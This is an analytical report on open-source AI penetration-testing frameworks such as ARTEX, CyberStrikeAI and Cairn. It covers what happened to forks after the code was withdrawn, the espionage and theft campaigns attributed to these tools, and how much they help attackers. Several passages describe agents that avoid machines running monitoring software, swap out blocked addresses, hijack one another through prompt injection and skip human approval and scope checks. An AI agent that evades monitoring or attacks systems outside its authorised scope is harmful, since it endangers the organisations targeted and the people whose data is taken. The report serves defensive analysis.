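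The timing of the English translation's forks fits this explanation better than it fits a reaction to the removal. The translation gained about 150 forks a day over the whole period, but on 20 November it was gaining one roughly every two minutes, or about 720 a day. That was six weeks after the original disappeared and one week after the FBI's notice. If people had been rushing to save copies because the original was gone, they should have done so in October.

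Publicity can also raise the count without adding users. When a security company publishes the addresses of consoles it has linked to attacks, the operators have good reason to move them to new addresses, and each moved console is then counted as new.

ARTEX originally had a Chinese interface, which kept out many people who could not read it. Guillaume Valadon, who heads cybersecurity research at the company GitGuardian, told ABC News that even his grandmother could use ARTEX. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike joked that it would probably be easy for her "as long as she speaks Mandarin". The English version removed that obstacle, and its stars suggest a large audience. But among the consoles whose page title Intezer could read, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean.

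If the same split holds for the rest, there were about 6,700 Chinese-language consoles. At most 831 of them existed before the removal, so at least 5,900 were new, or nearly 900 a week. Translation can therefore explain only about a fifth of the growth. Some English speakers may have been running the Chinese version, since a console's language depends on the build and not the operator, but the translation is unlikely to explain those consoles. Star counts can also be a misleading measure of use, since the English version had about ten times as many stars as the original but accounted for a minority of the consoles.

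These explanations are partly connected to the removal. The translator may have posted the English version because the original was gone, which is fairly plausible since both happened on the same date. Some of the press coverage was about the withdrawal and its failure. To that extent the removal contributed to the growth, though nobody has measured by how much.

### What would separate the causes

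The obvious comparison is with CyberStrikeAI, a similar framework that ThreatBook did not withdraw until November, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI After Hackers Use It* (2026). For several weeks in October, users could still get CyberStrikeAI from its owner but could get ARTEX only from copies. Intezer searched for ARTEX and its rivals by the same method over the same months, and found a much higher total for ARTEX than for any of the others, even though it is the newest. Testing whether withdrawal affected ARTEX's spread would require weekly counts of new consoles for both tools before and after 8 October, rather than totals.

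If CyberStrikeAI grew about as fast as ARTEX in those weeks, general interest in AI hacking tools would be the better explanation. If ARTEX started growing faster than CyberStrikeAI just after 8 October, the removal would be a plausible cause, but so would press coverage, which was much heavier for ARTEX than for its rivals. ThreatBook's later withdrawal provides a second test at a different point in the news. A sudden rise after each removal would be hard to attribute to coverage of ARTEX.

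Daily figures for ARTEX alone would help almost as much, because the possible causes should affect them differently. Any effect of the removal should begin on 8 October. Any effect of publicity should follow the big announcements, starting with Microsoft's on 21 October, and any effect of the translation should be limited to English-language consoles. The best evidence that the removal drove people to ARTEX would be a jump in Chinese-language consoles during the 13 days between the removal and Microsoft's post. Even that jump could partly reflect earlier publicity, because some reports of misuse came out before the removal and prompted it.

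Either comparison would mix attackers with researchers, and researchers are the group most likely to respond to news. To tell them apart, someone would have to match the consoles with attacks. Shadowserver is well placed to try, because it runs honeypots (decoy machines that record attempts to break into them) as well as scans. It began its daily scans too late to have figures for ARTEX from before 8 October, but if another author withdraws a framework it already tracks, it will have figures from before and after the withdrawal.

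## CyberStrikeAI and HexStrike AI: what forks keep, change and lose

ThreatBook had not written the framework it withdrew. CyberStrikeAI appeared on GitHub in late 2025, more than six months before ARTEX. *Open-source AI is accelerating the weaponization cycle* (Zafar, 2026) describes it as a bundle of more than a hundred existing attack tools that AI helps an operator run in sequence, with no new attack techniques. Researchers saw it running at at least 21 addresses during five weeks of January and February 2026, and attackers were already trying it against firewalls and remote-access equipment.

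### A company withdraws its tool

ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI towards the end of September 2026, more than six months after Zafar's article, so the misuse was already public. On 26 November ThreatBook announced that it was ending the free version immediately and had permanently removed it from GitHub and similar sites. It said it did this because attackers worldwide were using AI penetration testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI. An archived page from 10 October, cited by The Hacker News, shows over 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars, and the totals at removal were probably higher. Independent forks were still online on 30 November.

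The table compares this withdrawal with Autumn-27's. ARTEX's release date comes from Censys, as reported in YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

| | ARTEX | CyberStrikeAI |
|---|---|---|
| First public | 26 July 2026 | Late 2025 |
| Owner at withdrawal | A developer using a pseudonym | A security company, for about two months |
| Withdrawal | 8 October 2026 | 26 November 2026 |
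| Time in public | About ten weeks | About a year |
| Forks | Over 6,900 of the English translation by 24 November | Over 1,300 by 10 October |
| Announced successor | A closed-source version, with no more updates | A closed edition for verified companies |

ThreatBook had no more power over existing copies than Autumn-27 did, but it could at least say clearly what it had done. YAC News points out that outsiders cannot tell whether Autumn-27 deleted ARTEX or made it private, because GitHub shows the same "not found" page in both cases.

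A company has more control over future versions of a tool than over code it has already released. ThreatBook offers a closed edition of CyberStrikeAI, with advanced features, only to verified enterprises. Anyone can still get the free version from a fork, but not ThreatBook's later work. Withdrawing the public version can therefore keep improvements from the public, though this matters less if the forks keep up. To avoid leaks like Cobalt Strike's, ThreatBook would have to run the paid edition on its own servers instead of giving customers complete copies.

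The withdrawal also suits ThreatBook commercially, because a free version competes with a paid one. The stated reason may still be sincere, but the case is poor evidence that companies will give up a tool when doing so costs them money.

### What people change

The smallest useful change is a translation, such as the English version of ARTEX, which gives the tool no new abilities.

Some people only rename the tool. Forks of ARTEX circulate under names such as AntiFox and ScopeWeaver, some with innocuous page titles as a disguise. Renaming the tool does not improve its performance, and does not seem to reduce it. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes tests of AntiFox in a replica of a company's cloud account, where the agents began with limited access and reached a confirmed objective in 58 of 60 runs. The result shows that a renamed fork still worked well in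 November, after the original had gone. It cannot show whether the fork is better or worse than the original, because Tracebit had built the account with routes for an attacker to find and did not set the original ARTEX the same task.

A more ambitious change is to combine the framework with another tool. HexStrike AI connects AI assistants to security tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for a model to call outside programs. The person who made one of its public forks added BOAZ, which disguises attack code to test whether security software still detects it. Other people had written both programs. VPN Central's *HexStrike AI fork adds BOAZ integration for AI-driven red team workflows* reports that the fork lists 127 tools, compared with over 150 in the original, and that users must install 74 of the 127 themselves. The fork may have dropped some tools, or the two projects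 may count them differently.

That kind of work can matter, since attackers found CyberStrikeAI useful even though it was itself assembled from existing tools. But it doesn't always require a fork. ARTEX has an extension layer that uses the same protocol, so an operator can attach other tools without editing the framework. Cisco Talos found ARTEX on the same servers as several other attack programs, including AdaptixC2, and thinks the extension layer explains why.

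Some operators also compile the source code into private programs of their own. They do not have to publish what they changed, so these versions are the hardest to study.

### The study of 184 builds

ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for tampering, collected 184 compiled ARTEX programs. The Hacker News calls them operator builds from 11 forks. According to YAC News, the company sorted them into 11 fork families built on the same core.

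That is an average of about 17 builds for each family. The number of builds doesn't measure how many operators or modifications there are, because one maintainer can compile a new build after every small correction and one operator can keep several. The number 11 is more informative because it suggests that many builds descend from a few versions of the source code.

Defenders often respond to a new attack tool by loading a list of its known file fingerprints and internet addresses into their security software. Such a list works badly against ARTEX, which leaves no copy of itself on the victim's machine. ReversingLabs also found that the agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes and kept changing how they identified themselves to the systems they attacked. Because these changes happen while the tool is running, a list would go out of date even if nobody had forked ARTEX. Renamed forks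 are also harder to find by name, and a defence built for ARTEX under all its names would still miss other tools such as PentAGI and Cairn. The lists remain useful for checking old logs for past intrusions.

The shared core helps defenders who look for behaviour instead. Tracebit repeated its test with nine decoys in the account, and the agents touched at least one in all 59 runs but reached an objective in only 11. With five of the six models it tried, the median time to the first touch was under five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and designed the test, so real networks may give less impressive results. The reasoning is still sound, because an agent that searches widely is likely to touch something that no legitimate user would, and renaming a fork does not change how widely its agents search. A maintainer could try to make the agents more cautious, but that would probably slow the attack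 somewhat.

### How many forks contain new work?

People fork a project to change it, to propose a correction to its owner, or to keep a copy in case the original disappears. GitHub's fork count doesn't distinguish between these uses. No one appears to have published the share of ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI forks that contain new code.

The ReversingLabs study allows a rough guess at how many forks become substantially different versions. If each of the 11 families began with a single fork, there is about one family for every 600 forks of the English translation alone. If ReversingLabs missed nine families out of ten, there is still only about one for every 60. A fork with only a few altered lines would probably fall within an existing family and so not be counted separately. The sample also includes only programs that ReversingLabs could obtain, so it may leave out the private work of the most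 careful attackers.

GitHub records which changes a fork has that its parent lacks, so a researcher could get a better count by listing the forks with any changes and then reading those changes. They would need to be read because a new title and a new capability can each appear as one change.

Fork counts can also be faked. Netskope, a security company, studied a malicious GitHub project whose promoter made it look more credible by adding stars and forks from throwaway accounts. There is no sign that anyone did this for ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI, but the case is another reason not to assume that many forks mean many developers.

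Even an unmodified copy can help a tool spread, because it only has to be available and work. According to Cisco Talos, forks and copies almost certainly helped ARTEX spread among different groups of attackers.

### What the users of a fork take on

When the original owner leaves, users have to decide whom to trust. ThreatBook has a commercial interest in warning users about forks because it sells the alternative, but somebody had already tampered with a copy of ARTEX. A ready-to-run package on Docker Hub, a site for distributing such packages, contained a hidden backdoor that let outsiders control the computer running it. YAC News, citing a Cloud Security Alliance note of 6 November, reports about 9,000 downloads of the package and 62 internet-facing installations between 2 and 4 November.

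The second figure better indicates how many people were exposed, because one user or automated system can download a package many times. Based on Censys's count from about that time, perhaps one in 25 exposed ARTEX consoles was running the tampered version. The Cloud Security Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. Someone who did could steal clients' passwords from a legitimate tester or stolen data from a criminal.

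An experienced operator can avoid this danger by reading the source code and compiling it. A beginner is more likely to use the ready-made package and less likely to notice anything wrong with it. The risk of a bad copy is therefore greatest for beginners, who supposedly gain the most from these frameworks. Nobody has measured whether this risk deters any of them.

Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, includes a package of HexStrike AI, so its users can get the tool from an established distributor instead of choosing a fork. If HexStrike AI's author withdrew the tool, Kali's maintainers would have to decide separately whether to keep distributing it.

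Even a copy that nobody has tampered with has the flaws of the original. The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that NebuSec, a security company in San Francisco, set unmodified copies of ARTEX to attack decoy services. In 33 of 36 runs, ARTEX ran code that NebuSec had planted, and ran it in the same part of the system that holds the operator's passwords and keys. NebuSec chose the scenarios, and the agents ignored its cruder traps, so this is not an estimate of how often the method would work against real intruders. Baldur Security, a Danish consultancy, got a similar result with a different model but documented only one run. Neither company showed that it could then take over the underlying machine.

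Café Security Research found another weakness by reading ARTEX's code. ARTEX skips the step where a person could approve an agent's action, and it does not check the agents' commands against the list of systems they may attack. This matters little to a criminal, but a professional tester could break the law if an agent strays onto a network whose owner never gave permission.

With Autumn-27 gone, each fork's maintainer has to fix its flaws. On 30 November a researcher at Endor Labs reported a flaw in the English translation that let a hostile website take over one of the fork's agents. In a demonstration, he recovered a test password from another client's records. Ransomfeed's *ARTEX Prompt Injection consente il dirottamento del worker di penetration testing* reports that a corrected version came out the next day, though the update does not remove malicious files from systems already compromised.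 Other forks get the correction only if their maintainers copy it.

Such a repair protects everyone who runs the fork, including criminals, because the maintainer can't fix the flaw only for honest testers. A company under attack is better off if the attacker's fork is neglected and full of flaws than if it is well maintained.

### Who does the improving

Anyone may improve a public framework, but among thousands of forks, a few maintainers seem to do most of the visible work for a large audience. Besides the translation, there is a fork of ARTEX whose maintainer describes it as continuously maintained, and a few other forks have new names or extra tools. The evidence for this pattern is thin because it comes from the forks that reporters and security companies happened to notice, and private builds could contain a good deal of skilled work.

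The argument from forks requires only a few such people, because one competent maintainer can keep a tool usable for everyone who copies it. Its third premise, that the tool does not depend on its author, therefore still holds. But that premise does not support the idea that a large crowd is making the tool steadily more dangerous. A code host that wanted to slow the development of ARTEX could start with a handful of active forks instead of thousands of idle ones, though somebody else might then take over the work.

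Improvement can also come from outside the forks. ARTEX's documentation cited Cairn, a separate framework, as a design reference, so a developer can build on a rival's ideas without copying its code. Because the user chooses the model, a fork that nobody has updated since October may perform better once its operator connects it to a newer model. Maintainers may still have to adapt the code if the model provider changes how programs connect to its service.

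## Cairn and ARTEX intrusions: who the attackers were

Anyone can run these frameworks, but most of the intruders investigators have described in detail appear to have been experienced people working for governments. Several others remain unidentified, and whether the tools have enabled new people to attack depends largely on who those intruders are.

### Cairn: 25 operations by a small team

The best account of attacks with Cairn is *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes a campaign in August and September 2026. Mirko Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained access or took data at 10 of them. Seven of the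 targets were in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, four in human rights and civil society, and three in defence or defence policy. Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the campaign aimed to collect intelligence for Chinese interests. It believes that one operator or a small team ran the whole campaign and attempted all 19 intrusions within two weeks.

The operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. An AI model then reviewed the facts confirmed so far and chose one action, and Cairn ran it and recorded the result as a new fact. This loop ended when the model judged that it had reached the goal, when it ran out of options, or when the operator stopped it. Operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. We can't tell from these times how long a successful break-in took, because some of the short operations may have ended early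 without success.

At an industry standards body, the agents found dozens of weak accounts, and the attackers overwrote a document in a live ballot on a standard. At a teachers' union in the United States, the framework recorded access to more than a million member records, though that figure comes from the attackers' own log and not from the union.

People still did some of the work. They had added attack skills to Cairn that the public version lacks, and they chose which AI models to use. Before the agents began attacking one semiconductor equipment supplier, somebody had collected details of its remote-access system, including shared passwords for several sites. This preparation suggests that the team knew how to run an intrusion, although a beginner could have bought the passwords.

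The attackers are not known to have got into the other nine organisations. The overall success rate may be lower than 10 in 19, because EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that the researchers could not link every operation to a specific target.

### Vapor Panda: 200 targets in 11 days

Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a group it links to China. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 17 October, nine days after ARTEX's author withdrew the code. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American firms in the defence, nuclear and pharmaceutical industries.

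The group was experienced, having targeted mostly governments, think tanks and the energy sector since 2021. KIberblick's *ARTEX: Spionage mit KI-Agenten auf DeepSeek* (2026), a German summary of CrowdStrike's findings, adds that the group probably adopted ARTEX to gain more access in less time, not because it had a new mission.

Reports differ widely on how many targets were compromised. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, puts the number at about 140, while The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives nine. The larger number comes from CrowdStrike's statement that it had either confirmed a break-in or had moderate confidence of one at about 70% of the targets. The smaller number counts only organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders did something after getting in.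 At least twelve more organisations were subjected to password guessing and searches for credentials. Nine is therefore a safe minimum, and 140 is an estimate that could be well off. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from any government or victim.

*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a human operator directing a hierarchy of agents. The agents shared what they found, changed course when something blocked them and avoided machines that ran monitoring software. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads).

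Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that human intruders had typically entered up to 40 commands an hour over the past 15 years, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is about 38 times as many, but an agent that tries everything may need many commands to do what an expert does in a few. The number of organisations targeted is a better measure of what the group gained, since a human team would struggle to start on 18 new targets a day.

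### ConnectWise and the South Korean thefts

In its alert of 13 November, the FBI highlighted two campaigns that used ARTEX. One affected customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that stores copies of organisations' data. Attackers who compromise a supplier can often reach its customers too, and here they gained access to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts, according to the FBI.

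Microsoft attributed the attack to a group it calls Storm-0940, and Kapko notes that this activity was separate from Vapor Panda's. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), written for the cloud security company Wiz, describes Storm-0940 as aligned with the Chinese state and reports that it also tried to use ARTEX to compromise suppliers in other parts of the software industry. The FBI cites the same source for this attack and for its statement that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours, so the ConnectWise attackers may have been among the fast ones. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) says Canadian officials reported the same interval in cloud intrusions they handled. They and the FBI may be describing some of the same cases.

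The other campaign targeted South Korean financial institutions, where thieves took personal information about some 67,000 people. The FBI describes the motive as financial. CrowdStrike could not identify the attackers (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). They could have been beginners or professionals, since the size of the theft does not show how skilled they were.

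### Criminals and other users

McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating everything done with ARTEX as one campaign, because many unrelated people use it. They are tracking about a dozen campaigns, and give the most detail on an unidentified operator whose activity they call ARTEX-Harvester. Between late October and mid-November they tied it, with varying confidence, to more than a dozen organisations. The agents tried stolen passwords, open storage and public sign-up pages at many organisations at once, and most attempts seem to have failed. In one successful case, the agents used stolen access to private source code to get into the victim's cloud systems, where they collected more credentials and eventually took full control of a group of servers.

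Other reports describe attackers seeking credentials. *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point saw criminals use ARTEX to steal passwords and the certificates that mark software as coming from a trusted maker. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes attackers using a renamed fork of ARTEX to search for access to Amazon's cloud. The thefts of AI model access that Amazon reported fit this pattern. According to Sabin, the developer platform Railway and the blockchain company Chainstack also reported attacks involving ARTEX.

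Government-linked groups also appear repeatedly among the attackers. Zeljka Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) covers reports by CrowdStrike and the security company Kaspersky on Chinese-linked attackers who used ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. DiMolfetta's *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (2026) reports that Google found Cairn in an intrusion into the American aerospace sector. Greig adds that Amazon saw Chinese hackers use Cairn to break into several Asian universities, and that Microsoft reported in late November that prominent Chinese state groups were using ARTEX.

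Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, also describes an attack by Russian speakers. They used a system called exploit_agent, and Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the attack as the first of its kind. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that a framework, apparently the same one, attacked flaws without human input, but that software makers had already issued patches for them. As recently as September, Google had reported no fully autonomous attacks on real targets, according to SiliconANGLE. Whether this attack was the first depends on the definition, since Cairn's operators were already starting operations with a one-line goal in August.

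### Were any of them novices?

The table sets out what is publicly known about the main attackers.

| Campaign | Suspected attacker | Signs of earlier skill | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn, 25 operations | China-linked operator or small team | Modified the framework and prepared access in advance | Access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations |
| Vapor Panda | China-linked group | Active since 2021 | Nine confirmed victims, about 140 with likely ones |
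| ConnectWise | Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state | State backing and a well-chosen supplier | Access to over 2,250 customer accounts |
| South Korean finance | Unidentified, seeking money | Unknown | Data on about 67,000 people |
| ARTEX-Harvester | Unidentified | Unknown | Activity at over a dozen organisations, at least one deep intrusion |
| exploit_agent | Russian speakers | Unknown | Attack without human input |

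None of these attackers is a confirmed novice. Too little is known about the thieves in South Korea and the operator of ARTEX-Harvester to rule out that they were novices. If the Russian speakers wrote exploit_agent themselves, they were competent programmers.

Carelessness does not show that an attacker is a beginner, because experienced intruders can evidently be just as careless with a new tool. McCarthy and Ramati found that many ARTEX users protect their own servers badly. They explain that the framework exposed its console to the internet by default, often with a standard password, and that many operators never changed this. That would account for many of the open consoles that puzzled Censys. Beginners make this kind of mistake, but Vapor Panda, with five years of experience, also left its controller exposed at times, which is how CrowdStrike obtained transcripts of its agents at work.

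An intruder's behaviour inside a victim's network is also a poor clue. Investigators could once judge intruders partly by how well they chose their next step, but now the model may have chosen it. To recognise an experienced attacker, they need other evidence, such as links to an earlier campaign or changes to the framework's code. A real beginner has no earlier campaigns, so investigators would probably file the case under "unidentified". We would therefore expect the lack of named novices whether there were many or none.

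Publicity makes the record even less representative. An espionage campaign against foreign ministries is more likely to get a detailed report than a clumsy theft from a small business, and security companies often learn most about attackers who left a server open. They also see only attacks that somebody detected. Vapor Panda's agents avoided machines with monitoring software, so CrowdStrike may have missed some of their most successful work.

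The investigators have commercial interests. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Wiz sell protection against these attacks, and Unit 42's report opens with a list of related products. The reports also aren't fully independent of each other. Wiz describes Google's researchers as internal partners, and much of the FBI's alert cites research by others. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks using AI agents in September and 126 in October, but part of the increase could come from analysts learning to recognise them.

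### The FBI and CISA on skill

The FBI says that ARTEX helps people with minimal expertise, and CISA says that the frameworks change neither the techniques nor the weaknesses targeted. Both can be true, because a tool can let more people attack without changing what an attack consists of.

The documented cases better support CISA's view. Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of attacks but not their complexity, and Meyers likewise saw nothing new in Vapor Panda's methods apart from speed and scale. The weaknesses in both the Cairn and ARTEX cases were mostly things like poor passwords, badly configured cloud services and old flaws the victims had not fixed.

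One possible exception is the intrusions at the Asian universities, where Greig reports that the attackers allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. If that is right, CISA's statement is too strong, because nobody could have targeted that flaw until Cairn helped to find it. It would take more cases like this, and confirmed ones, to overturn the general pattern.

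The FBI lists a lower barrier to entry among ARTEX's risks and cites two outside reports in support, but it doesn't identify a beginner behind either of the two main campaigns it describes. The best evidence for its view comes from the Cairn operations, where the attackers typed a domain name and a one-line goal, which almost anyone can do. But these attackers had also modified the framework and gathered passwords, and it is unclear how many of the ten break-ins would have worked without those modifications and passwords.

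OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* summarises a Unit 42 investigation of an earlier attacker who used a general-purpose agent program rather than ARTEX or Cairn. The AI searched for vulnerable targets, found attack tools and started attacks on its own, but the attacker did the confirmed damage manually. A beginner with the same system might have got little more than a list of targets. Newer models and purpose-built frameworks have probably narrowed the gap between beginners and skilled attackers, as the exploit_agent case suggests.

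A change in scale can matter even if every technique is old. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) reports an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents are now cheap enough to run that they can search a small organisation's forgotten websites and old code as thoroughly as a skilled person would. That kind of attack is new to the organisation, although CISA would be right to call its techniques familiar.

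This also changes what "lower barriers" means. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a warning about attackers with fewer resources, who may lack staff rather than skill. Five competent criminals who can now do the work of fifty would fit that warning, but they would not be the novices the FBI has in mind. The public record contains good evidence that small teams can do more, but so far only plausible reasoning that beginners can too.

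### Noise, and why it may not save the victim

ARTEX and similar tools are easy to notice. McCarthy and Ramati describe agents that guess passwords in bulk, test every page they can find and even label their own work as a penetration test. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), released on 5 December, lists other signs of automation, such as very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and prompt use of newly found credentials. A patient human spy would try to avoid leaving most of these signs.

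But somebody has to act on the alert. Roth points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to take an important system offline takes an hour. If an intruder needs three hours to gain privileged access, that decision uses up a third of the available time, and staff may not see the first alert immediately. Blocking the attacker's address seldom works, since ARTEX-Harvester used more than 220 addresses against a single target.

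The attacker may not mind being caught afterwards. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sabin that thieves succeed if they get the data out before anyone intervenes, and that hackers working for governments could use that time to disrupt critical systems. Being easy to detect is a bigger problem for a spy who wants to stay in a network for months, so Vapor Panda's choice of ARTEX is a little surprising. Perhaps the group expected to lose some of its access and thought 200 attempts would leave it with enough.

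The agents are also good at finding systems that few people monitor. According to the FBI's November alert, ARTEX does well against neglected systems such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. There may be no specific person assigned to respond to security warnings from these systems.

Noise helps defenders more when the attack is slow or their response is automatic. A Cairn operation that lasts 50 hours gives staff two days to notice it. In at least one ARTEX intrusion, according to the FBI, security software blocked the agents' attempts to reach the servers that control a company's user accounts. In its December notice, the FBI recommends that systems also cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the action afterwards. But a false alarm can then cut off legitimate users or stop a production system, which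 is presumably why many organisations have left the decision to a person.

Even organisations that respond quickly may need outside help to find out what the intruders took and remove them. Hultquist said that companies providing this help were at capacity and some were turning cases away. Greig, citing Reuters, reports that such companies saw between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. Turning away cases loses these companies revenue, which suggests the demand is real, though they also have an interest in making the threat sound serious. Not all of the extra breaches involved AI frameworks, but victims of those that did have to compete with all the others for the same responders.

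## Marginal uplift: what a public tool adds to what attackers already had

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the extra harm from misuse that a release causes beyond what closed models or older technology already allow. The same reasoning works for attack code, where it means comparing attackers who have a framework with attackers who lack one. Reports of intrusions do not make that comparison.

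### The method and its limits

The method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much harm of this kind already happens without the release.
3. List the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that the release adds to the harm, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition, including with new defences.
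6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but on their own they did not show that open models had made anything worse.

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had programs for this, such as fuzzers, which feed unexpected input to software until something breaks. Defenders could run the same programs, and some companies paid outsiders to report flaws. In early 2024 the team knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with an open model, so they judged the marginal risk low. They assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools and would invest in using them. They assessed only the search for flaws, because writing malicious code is a different threat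 that needs its own analysis.

The paper acknowledges that the method cannot settle whether a tool should be released, since it does not weigh the risk against the benefits or consider the downsides of withholding the tool. It also misses dangers that nobody has thought of. A tool has no record of misuse on the day of its release, so a search for real cases will find nothing, however dangerous the tool is. Experiments can fill that gap if somebody runs them in time.

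A later version appears in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It keeps the comparison with existing tools but asks developers to test what a skilled attacker could get out of a model after modifying it, and to test again whenever the training, tools or agent abilities change materially. Models more capable than the best closed ones would get the most scrutiny, and those well below them a lighter check. Z.AI has an interest in this approach, because a strong closed rival makes its own releases look less risky. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues concede that most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against a baseline.

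Connecting a framework's code to a better model is the equivalent of modifying a model. Attackers may then achieve more with the framework than its author's tests suggested, but its marginal uplift could still fall if the new model does nearly as well without the framework.

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 skilled groups and 1,000 novices, and a new free tool lets both attack more targets.

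| | Targets per attacker per week | Success rate | Breaches per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled groups, no AI tools | 2 | 10% | 20 |
| Novices, no AI tools | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Skilled groups, new tool | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Novices, new tool | 5 | 2% | 100 |

The total rises from 21 breaches a week to 200, so the tool adds 179 compared with a world that has no such tools. If a free rival already gave attackers 80% of that total, or 160 breaches a week, the new tool would add only 40. Somebody willing to accept 100 extra breaches a week would reject the release on the first baseline and approve it on the second.

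Both sums are correct, and which one to use depends on who is deciding. An author choosing whether to publish cannot remove the rival, so that decision is responsible for 40. A legislature that could somehow restrict every such tool should use the 179.

Developers often say that somebody else will soon publish a similar tool, but that reduces the harm added by their own release only once the other tool is out. If that is 13 weeks away, publishing now adds 179 breaches a week until then, or 2,327 in total.

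The two groups also gain in different ways. The skilled groups' success rate does not rise, so their extra 80 breaches come entirely from attacking more targets. The novices make five times as many attempts, which alone would raise their total from 1 breach to 5. Their higher success rate alone would raise it to 20, and the two changes together raise it to 100.

### Judging releases one at a time

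Suppose a regulator allows any tool that adds fewer than 40 breaches a week to the best tool already available. Five successive releases that each add about 36 would all pass, taking the weekly total from 21 to 200. Each developer could truthfully say that their tool made little difference. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound this way and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. A regulator could also compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available two years earlier.

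Withdrawals have the same problem in reverse. If both tools in the example are online and every attacker uses the better one, removing the weaker tool prevents no breaches. Removing the better tool prevents only 40 a week, because its users switch to the rival. Removing both prevents 179 a week. Even without forks, an author acting alone could therefore achieve much less than several acting together.

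### People with and without AI

Few experiments have compared people attacking with and without AI. An early one, in DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, had only four participants, three of whom had never written code. In June 2023 they played online hacking games using either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT helped the novices produce working commands faster, but they were bad at noticing when it was wrong.

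The research organisation RAND ran a much larger trial at the request of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to leading AI models of 2025, and everyone attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it.

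Most of these differences were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them. This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because the 157 people were split into small groups by skill and access to AI. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks could hardly reveal any uplift. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, and the researchers think AI gave them enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Refusals also hindered the people with AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to ask at least three more times.

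The trial ended in January 2026, and its results were out of date by April. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The instructions they gave it contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stuck processes. One model exploited progress that a different model had left on a target, so some of the times may be a little too short.

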